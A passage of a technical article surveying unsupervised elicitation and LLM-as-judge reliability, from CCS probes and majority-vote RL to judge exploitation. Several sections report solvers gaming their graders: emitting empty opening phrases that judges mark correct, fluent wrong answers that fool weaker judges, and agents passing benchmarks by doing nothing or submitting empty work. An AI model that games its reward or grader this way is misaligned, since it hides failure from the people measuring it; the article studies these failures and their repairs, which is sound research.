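Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth, because for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that outputs that feature has zero loss. To see whether training finds such probes, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and in a substantial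 number of the 50 CCS runs, the probe perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

CCS's safeguards do not exclude such features. A probe that detects "Banana" is consistent and confident, and subtracting the averages does not remove the difference between "Banana" and "Shed". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the subtraction as removing the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

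Subtracting the averages can also remove the difference between true and false statements. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so the wording and the truth vary together. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. As they expected, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. But when all were incorrect, it did at least as well as on balanced data, although the same argument predicts that it would do worse.

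They also tested several label-free methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods that learned from these sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a separate, easy task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, because the imbalance did not affect it.

### Labels that predict one another

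The method of Wen and colleagues, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a whole set of labels. It gives each set the score

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a weight. A pretrained model supplies the probabilities by reading the other examples with their labels and predicting the one left out. Wen and colleagues then train a model on the best set found.

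They call giving every example the same label a "degenerate" solution that artificially inflates the first term. Suppose the model predicts each label with probability 0.8 when the labels are right, and 0.99 when they are all "True". Over 1,000 examples, the log-probabilities add up to −223 for the right labels and −10 for the all-"True" labels.

The contradictions are meant to exclude this solution, but how well they do so depends on the task:

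- In Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses, each example claims that one response is better than the other. A claim contradicts its reverse if both have the same label, so "True" everywhere and "False" everywhere both contradict themselves on every pair. Like a reward for judging both orders correctly, this rules out always preferring the response in the same position.
- In TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and in a set of mathematical solutions, two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. This rules out "True" everywhere. "False" everywhere contains no contradiction and remains allowed.

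The penalty for contradictions is also small. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. In the example above, labelling every claim "True" would then raise the first term by about 21 for each pair of opposite claims and add a penalty of 2, since the formula counts each contradiction twice. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so they added a repair step in which, whenever two labels clash, the search compares the consistent alternatives and picks the one with the highest score.

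Without the consistency rules, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with every item given the same label. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately, so something else usually keeps the labels mixed there. The starting point may help, since ICM begins with eight random labels, which are all the same less than 1% of the time. True labels may also be easier for the pretrained model to predict than they are in the example.

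With the rules in place, ICM reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0% for training on the true labels and 63.0% for CCS. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute such results to what the model learned in pretraining. They prove that preferring coherent labels amounts to preferring labels that are easy to compress given the model's expectations, and that this works when those expectations are close to the truth. A constant label is very easy to compress, but their objective penalises it by also including accuracy on a few labelled examples.

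Without such examples, ICM can settle on any concept that is natural to the model and satisfies the rules. On Alpaca, labels that always favour the longer response never contradict each other, and each is easy to predict from the others. ICM can also miss the intended concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that rule.

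Canavan and colleagues found a more realistic case in statements from a fact-checking website. They asked for factual correctness, but the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. One of these methods, which is related to ICM but takes less compute, repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

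Economists have studied the same problem in peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people for honest reports, such as restaurant ratings, when nobody can check them. If two reviewers earn money whenever they agree, they earn the most by both giving every restaurant the same rating.

Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this problem in 2013 for reports with two possible values. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, restate the scheme and extend it. Each person reports on several items without knowing which ones will count for what. The expected payment is

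chance of agreement on the same item − chance of agreement across different items.

The table applies this to two reporters who say whether solutions are correct, when half of them are.

| What both reporters do | Same item | Different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "correct" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge independently, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
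| Judge as above, then reverse every report | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Say "correct" if the solution is longer than average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Constant reporters always agree, whether they judge the same item or different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Independent judges who are each right with probability 0.8 agree on the same item when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They agree half the time on different items, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues show that the payment is zero if even one of the two reporters ignores the items, so memorising the class frequencies also earns nothing.

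The payment is closely related to discrimination. If a share p of the items is correct and the reporters' errors are independent within each class, it equals

2 × p × (1 − p) × (first reporter's discrimination) × (second reporter's discrimination).

For the judges in the table, this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. If a judge's partner is fixed and accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, the judge can raise its payment only by discriminating better, whatever the class frequencies. Suppose two judges each accept 70% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and 10% of the solutions are correct. Under plain agreement they earn 0.80, less than the 1 that two constant judges earn. Subtracting agreement across items lowers the first pair's payment to 0.065 and the constant judges' to 0.

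Reversed reports earn as much as honest ones in the table, and CCS has the same ambiguity. Shared surface features are a more serious problem, because following the length rule earns almost three times as much as judging honestly. Gao and others warned of such coordination in a 2016 paper, cited by Shnayder and colleagues, and proposed checking a random share of reports against the truth.

A large share of items may have to be checked, or the payment for checked items may have to be much higher. Suppose a checked report is paid by the same formula, with the true label in place of the partner's report. Honest judges then earn 0.3 on checked items, and the length rule earns nothing if length is unrelated to correctness. If checked and unchecked items are paid at the same rate, honest judging earns more than the length rule only when more than half the items are checked. If only 10% are checked,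 the rate for those items must be about ten times as high as for unchecked ones.

Pairing two copies of one language model also works poorly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always give the same verdict and accept half the items, their reward is 0.5, whether they are right 80% of the time or judge only by length.

With more than two grades, reporters can gain by merging neighbouring ones, for instance by giving a 1 to every essay that deserves a 1 or a 2. In 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition that makes honesty the best strategy held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Their version of the scheme therefore also rewards pairs of different grades that occur together more often than chance. No strategy then earns more than honesty, and reports that ignore the items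 still earn nothing.

### Solvers rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Developers also use agreement to train solvers when they have no answer key. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer serves as the label, and each attempt that gives this answer earns a reward of 1. This reward does not subtract agreement across questions, so a model that answered "7" to every problem would earn the maximum.

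Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, compared majority voting with two rewards for a model's certainty, one for low entropy (predictions that concentrate on few options) and one called self-certainty. They trained three models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Under both certainty rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose and then collapsed. Under majority voting, accuracy was unsteady, and the smallest model's attempts at a problem quickly converged on a single answer.

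JURY-RL adds a proof step to majority voting. A program tries to prove the majority answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. If the proof succeeds, attempts with that answer earn 1 and the others 0, so a popular answer can't earn this reward without a proof. With this reward, accuracy rose steadily and the answers stayed varied.

If the proof fails, a fallback called ResZero slightly penalises the majority answer and ranks the rest by popularity. Suppose five of the eight attempts answer A, two answer B and one answers C. The rewards are about −0.002 for each A, +0.108 for each B and −0.204 for C. They add up to zero, and the rarest answer gets by far the largest penalty, even if it is correct. If all eight attempts answer A, every reward is zero, so the fallback cannot move a model away from a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

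Chen and colleagues also tested other fallbacks. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Low entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
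| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Chen and colleagues think the poor scores for "proof, otherwise majority vote" suggest that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. But as written, the formulas make this reward identical to plain majority voting, because attempts with the majority answer earn 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet the two runs with the largest model differ by about 7 points. Either the implementations differ in some other way, or training with the same reward can end very differently, perhaps depending on when collapse begins. The gains of 1 to 3 points over majority voting are therefore weaker evidence for JURY-RL than the training curves, which show collapse under the certainty rewards and steady progress with proofs.

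Proof checking doesn't exclude every wrong answer either. A language model must first translate the problem into Lean, and a proof of a mistranslated problem can support a wrong answer. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed proof checking were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model judge.

### A verifier trained on majority answers

Majority labels can also train a verifier. In CoVerRL, by Pan and colleagues, a single model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer serves as the label. The model then checks up to eight solutions with that answer, and the problem stays in training only if the model approves most of them. For each majority solution it checks, the model also checks a solution with the least common answer. It is rewarded for accepting the majority solution and for rejecting the other, so always giving the same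 verdict would earn the reward in only half of these checks.

When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with majority voting alone, without the verifier, about 95% of the rewards were right at the start, although only about 70% of the majority answers were. This is because when the majority is wrong, other wrong answers still correctly earn 0. As the model's answers converge, fewer such answers remain, and if all attempts agreed, the rewards would be right only as often as the majority answers. The share of right rewards fell to about 80% during training. With CoVerRL it stayed above 90%, and the share of right majority answers among the problems kept for training rose from 75% to 88%.

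Pan and colleagues tested whether the design of the verifier's training matters by combining majority labels with an earlier method that does not balance the verdicts. In this run with Llama-3.2-3B, the verifier came to reject nearly everything, as verifiers trained on true labels have also done. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and accuracy on first attempts also collapsed. They attribute the failure to the fact that solutions labelled correct resemble one another, while those labelled incorrect vary widely. But this run also used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, instead of GRPO, so it does not isolate the effect of balancing.

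The theoretical argument for balancing concerns GRPO's updates. Let h⁺ be the verifier's chance of accepting a majority solution and h⁻ its chance of accepting a rare one. In a large group of verdicts, the rewards have a standard deviation of

σ = √(h × (1 − h)).

Pan and colleagues derive that the push towards accepting majority solutions is proportional to σ⁺, and that the push towards rejecting rare ones is proportional to σ⁻. The derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only near h = 0.5, but the result is exact if the push acts on the log-odds of acceptance. When the numbers of checks are equal and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are similar, the update resembles direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to prefer one output over another. Pushes that would change the verifier's verdict on both solutions in the same way cancel out, so it learns from the contrast between them.

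For example, suppose the verifier accepts 80% of majority solutions and 20% of rare ones. Both values of σ are 0.4, so with equal numbers of each, the net push on a bias shared by all verdicts is zero. With three rare solutions for every majority one, the net push is 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.8, towards rejection, although the verifier is equally accurate on both. Equal numbers can also correct a lenient verifier. If it accepts 95% of majority solutions and 60% of rare ones, the pushes are 0.22 towards acceptance and 0.49 towards rejection, so it becomes stricter. But if it accepts everything, both values of σ are zero, so there is no push to correct it.

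Balanced training clearly improved the verifier, but it is not always more accurate than a constant verdict. The table compares the two for Qwen2.5-7B, assuming the reported accuracies refer to the model's own first attempts. The constant verdict is "correct" on MATH500 and "wrong" on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attempts that are right | Constant verdict | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
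| MATH500 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AMC | 47.6% | 52.4% | 70.9% |
| AIME24 | 14.6% | 85.4% | 58.8% |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The verifier scores lower than the constant answer on the two benchmarks where the solver is weakest. This is consistent with the verifier being too lenient there because it learned from evenly mixed labels. Before training, its accuracy on every benchmark was only 4 to 8 points above the solver's, which is the accuracy it would get by approving every answer.

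Balancing also does not correct errors in the majority labels. A verifier can earn the full reward by learning what popular answers look like, even when they are wrong. The filter removes some of these errors. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it rejected about 5% of correct ones. If a popular wrong answer passes the filter, it becomes a label, and training rewards the solver for repeating it and the verifier for accepting it.

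## Empty answers that a grader accepts

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that learned to earn its reward without answering the questions. By the end of training, it replied to almost every question with only a short phrase that would normally introduce a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

### How the training run collapsed

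The solver, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, on 30,000 questions from a web-based collection, with four responses per question. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It received the question, a reference answer and the solver's response, and only had to check whether the response's final answer matched the reference. It output "YES" for a reward of 1 or "NO" for 0.

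During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the solver 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same phrase and nearly all the rest with similar phrases.

Real attempts would probably have earned less than the empty phrase. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that accepted 33.6% of incorrect solutions to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If the judge in this run erred at similar rates, it would accept 59% of the attempts of a solver that was right half the time. Even a solver that was always right would get only 84% of its answers accepted, compared with 90% for the empty phrase.

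*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that the solver still has to produce an empty answer before training can reinforce it. This need not happen often. A solver that stopped after its opening phrase once in 1,000 responses would do so about 120 times in a run of 120,000. Under GRPO, the reinforcement is stronger on hard questions, because the accepted empty answer may be the only response in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight, its advantage is then +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group earns the reward.

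Wrongly rejecting good answers tends to do less damage than accepting bad ones. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Training was slow to start but did not collapse. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector fail. Both models still had to solve the problem to earn the reward, which isn't necessary when a judge accepts empty answers.

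### Acceptance rates by judge and dataset

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers on a range of judges. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were opening words or phrases in several languages. The questions came from two general collections and three mathematical ones: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (a competition). Every acceptance was an error, and the prompt had told the general-purpose judges to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the percentage accepted, averaged over the ten answers. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one dataset.

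| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
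| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

When a judge is used to train a solver, the highest acceptance rate for any empty answer matters more than the average, because one answer that works is enough to earn the solver rewards. General-Verifier, a model trained to compare answers with references, accepts fewer than 10% of the empty answers on average, but it accepts one particular empty answer on 87% of the AIME questions. Banning the known phrases would not be enough, since GPT-4o also accepted new phrases with similar meanings.

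Ordinary tests do little to reveal this weakness. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of real answers with human labels, Qwen2.5-72B grades 94.3% of answers correctly and Llama-3-70B 92.5%.

Judges that compare two answers have a similar weakness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies with those of a reference model, giving the same reply to every instruction achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%.

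All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have quite different rates. Judges can also err towards rejecting. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct responses in one test but accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones.

### Why a judge might accept an empty answer

A larger judge can accept more empty answers than a smaller one. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted many more empty answers. Those with 7 and 14 billion accepted few and also judged real answers well, but those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more again.

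Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause varies with model size. The smallest model may reject any text that looks different from the reference, and the next two may accept a loose resemblance. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models can compare the response with the reference properly. The largest models may solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the solver's response. Their verdict would then not depend on the response, so an empty answer would score as well as a full solution.

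As evidence, Zhao and colleagues report that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself, and that leaving the question out of the prompt greatly reduced the errors, especially for large judges. They call the explanation preliminary.

In another of their experiments, four judges reasoned in writing before the verdict, which was decided by majority vote over five samples. If a judge solves the question itself, it should then accept empty answers most often on easy questions, where its own solution usually matches the reference. The table gives the percentage of empty answers accepted without and with written reasoning.

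| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

When they write out their reasoning, all four judges accept the most empty answers on GSM8K and the fewest on AIME, as the explanation predicts. Reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B far worse at judging answers to school arithmetic problems but hardly changed its verdicts on competition problems, few of which it can solve.

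The explanation works less well when judges give verdicts without reasoning. Llama-3-70B then accepts slightly more empty answers on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME problems are much harder to solve, so something else must lead it to accept them. Even the pattern with reasoning may arise because a judge has learned that solvers usually get easy questions right and accepts on that basis. Pairing an empty answer with a wrong reference would help to separate the two explanations. A judge that solves the question itself would reject the answer because its own solution differs from the reference, while a judge that relies on how easy the question is would still accept. Zhao and colleagues do not report this test.

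### Training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues' repair adds empty answers to the judge's training data. They started with 160,000 real responses, which Qwen2.5-72B had labelled by comparing them with reference answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it "NO". These sentences typically restate the task without solving any of it. None matched any of the ten test answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

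An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 real responses, so comparison with it shows the effect of adding the truncated answers. In the table, kappa measures agreement with human graders, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted | Highest rate | Kappa | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
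|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.2% |
| 7B, real responses only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.5% |
| 7B, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.4% |
| 32B, with truncated answers | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.15% | 86.8% |

Ordinary training in grading accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The untrained model used a different prompt, which may account for part of the drop. The truncated answers removed most of what remained and reduced the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did not make the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading, since the two trained 7-billion-parameter judges differ only slightly in accuracy and neither is consistently better.

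The model that labelled the 160,000 responses accepts two thirds of empty answers, but the smaller judge trained on its labels accepts almost none. The labelling model judged real attempts well, and the smaller judge learned from those verdicts to compare answers. It did not learn to accept empty answers because the training data did not show that weakness.

Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed sets of answers and do not report repeating the collapsed run with a repaired judge. Such tests can mislead in both directions because they don't measure which answers a solver will learn to write. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites a case in which a small judge accepted many worthless answers in fixed tests, yet solvers did not exploit it in training. They did exploit a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from the same model.

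### When doing nothing is correct

A grader that applies a fixed rule can also accept an empty answer, sometimes correctly. In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and can change a database of bookings or orders. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and for some tasks also checks the agent's replies for required text. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse, leaving the database unchanged.

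An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. That is about two tasks fewer than the 6.0% Zhu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two groups counted differently. To test whether the program catches real mistakes, Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change in a recorded run that had passed, and the score fell from 1 to 0. The program therefore works as intended where the task requires a change. On the impossible tasks, however, the final database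 is the same whether the agent refused for the right reason or did nothing.

People read the score as the share of requests the agent can handle, so it overstates the agent's ability. If an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, including all 38 that need no change, it has completed 22 of the other 62, or 35%.

The ranking of agents can change too. Suppose a capable agent completes half of the feasible tasks and correctly refuses half of the impossible ones, for a score of 50%. A weaker agent completes only 30% of the feasible tasks but passes all the impossible ones because it gives up whenever a request looks complicated. It scores 0.62 × 0.30 + 0.38, or about 57%.

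Reporting scores on feasible and infeasible tasks separately would reveal this, since an agent that does nothing completes none of the feasible ones. Requiring evidence of the refusal, such as a ticket lookup and an explanation to the customer, would stop such an agent from passing the infeasible tasks.

Some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on websites, have no answer, and the agent should say so. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these tasks accepts an empty reply instead.

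### Credit for the form of an empty submission

Rules can also reward empty work even when doing nothing is clearly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. A program grades each submission out of 100 on qualities such as correctness, completeness and good record-keeping. The researchers gave it three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records and also measured each one's true F1 against the correct records.

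| Submission | Grader's score | True F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records, but a tidy log and description | 0.648 | 0 |

The grader never uses the correct records. For "correctness", it only checks that the number of submitted rows matches the number the agent declared, so an empty submission passes if the agent declared zero rows. Invented data with a good description received full credit, but in another test, a submission of correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398 points.

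An agent trained on this score would have a strong reason to make an empty submission. If a failed attempt scores 0, as it does when the agent never submits, attempting the task scores higher on average than an empty submission only if the agent succeeds more than 66% of the time (0.648 / 0.987).

Empty submissions also occur in practice. When Zhang and colleagues required models to do the whole task themselves, Llama-3.3-70B submitted no usable records. The grader still gave it 0.523 on a test of removing duplicates, where its true F1 was 0. In the benchmark's original set-up, the surrounding software had done all the difficult steps, so every model submitted the same correct data and neither the grader's score nor the true F1 distinguished them.

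### Stronger judges and fluent wrong answers

Wang (2026) tested whether stronger judges are harder to exploit in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang used GRPO to train two small solvers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The judges saw the problem and the solution but had no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang counted an answer as accepted if the judge scored it above a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training.

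The table gives the results for the smaller solver, which got 33% of held-out problems right at the start. Each judge's AUROC is from before training.

| Judge | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Solver's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
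| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best judge came to accept nearly half of them, and 54% with the larger solver. Size alone is a poor predictor of this rate, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89%.

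None of the judges clearly made a solver better at arithmetic. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding the larger solver for answers that were actually correct raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the problem for that solver was the judge's reward. The smaller solver did not clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat results with the judges are harder to interpret.

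Wang also asked whether a judge's resistance to exploitation depends on its own strength or on its lead over the solver. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is about six times the size of the small solver, and the 7-billion-parameter judge is about five times the size of the larger solver. If resistance depended on the lead, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one, but its solver exploited it about 3.5 times sooner. This favours the judge's own strength as the explanation, but Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the two. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the solver, and those two models were about equally good at arithmetic, so the study hardly covers solvers that are stronger than their judge.

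Wang read 220 of the answers that fooled these judges, and most were fluent, confident solutions rather than empty answers. The first error was a wrong approach in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one example, every step was correct until the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the solvers were not fooling the judges by writing more.

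This change from empty to fluent answers is more likely due to the solvers' initial training than to judges having learned to reject empty answers. Wang first trained both solvers on 2,000 complete solutions, so they would rarely have stopped after an opening phrase, and GRPO can't reinforce what a solver never writes. Zhao and colleagues started from a model without this training. Wang did not test whether the judges would reject empty answers, but two of the weaker judges accepted 88% and 97% of the wrong answers that had been cut off at the length limit.

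Training on truncated answers is unlikely to help against a fluent solution with one wrong sum. A reference answer would help more, since a judge that compares 31 with the correct 41 doesn't need to find the mistake. Without a reference, a second judge offers some protection. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's error rate, but those that had fooled the stronger two raised it by 7% to 36% of the possible increase. Each additional judge helps less, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

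## Tests of whether a judge reads its input

A judge's overall score rarely shows whether the judge used its input. A developer can test this by changing the input and checking whether the verdicts change, or by choosing test cases on which a judge loses points if it ignores part of the input.

### Removing part of the input

The simplest test removes something the judge should need. Such tests became well known in 2018 through datasets for natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers given only the second sentence did far better than chance because the writers had left clues in the wording, such as the negations that often appeared in contradictions. A high score on such a dataset was therefore weak evidence that a model had compared the two sentences.

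*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to reward models, which are judges that score a solution instead of giving a verdict. A solver wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each mathematics question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The researchers then repeated the selection without showing the reward model the question, and again with each solution paired with a different question. The table gives the share of picks that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

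| Solver and reward model | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama 8B scoring steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people overestimate how much the models understand the question. In the first row, selection added 2.1 points, and deleting the question removed 0.4 of them, or about a fifth of the benefit. Across the four rows, the deletion removed between 7% and 29% of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on the question.

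But success on partial input does not prove that a judge ignores the rest when it is available. Giving these reward models the wrong question removed the whole benefit for both Llama models and nine tenths of it for the larger Skywork model. This did more harm than leaving the question out, so the models did use the question when they had one. Without it, they could probably still check much of a solution, because a solution usually repeats the figures it works with, but they could not notice that a sound solution answers a different question.

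Deleting the solution is a better test for memorised class frequencies than deleting the question. A judge that has memorised only how often solvers succeed on each kind of question will give the same verdict when the solution is missing. Xu and colleagues came close to this test when they removed all the steps and left only the final answer. This changed the scores more than any of their other deletions, so these reward models were not judging from the question alone.

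Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the question from the prompt can even improve a judge that compares answers with a reference. The table shows how often two judges accepted empty answers with and without the question.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
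| Natural-Reasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |

On the mathematical questions, the larger judge's errors depended almost entirely on seeing the question, which it hardly needed to judge the answers. This fits the suggestion that large judges solve the question themselves. On Natural-Reasoning, the larger judge still accepts half of the empty answers when it has no question to solve, so those errors must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics, but caution that judging general reasoning often requires it. A developer who deletes the question should check that the judge still accepts correct answers, because a judge that rejected everything would also accept 0% of empty ones.

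### Comparing answers to the same question

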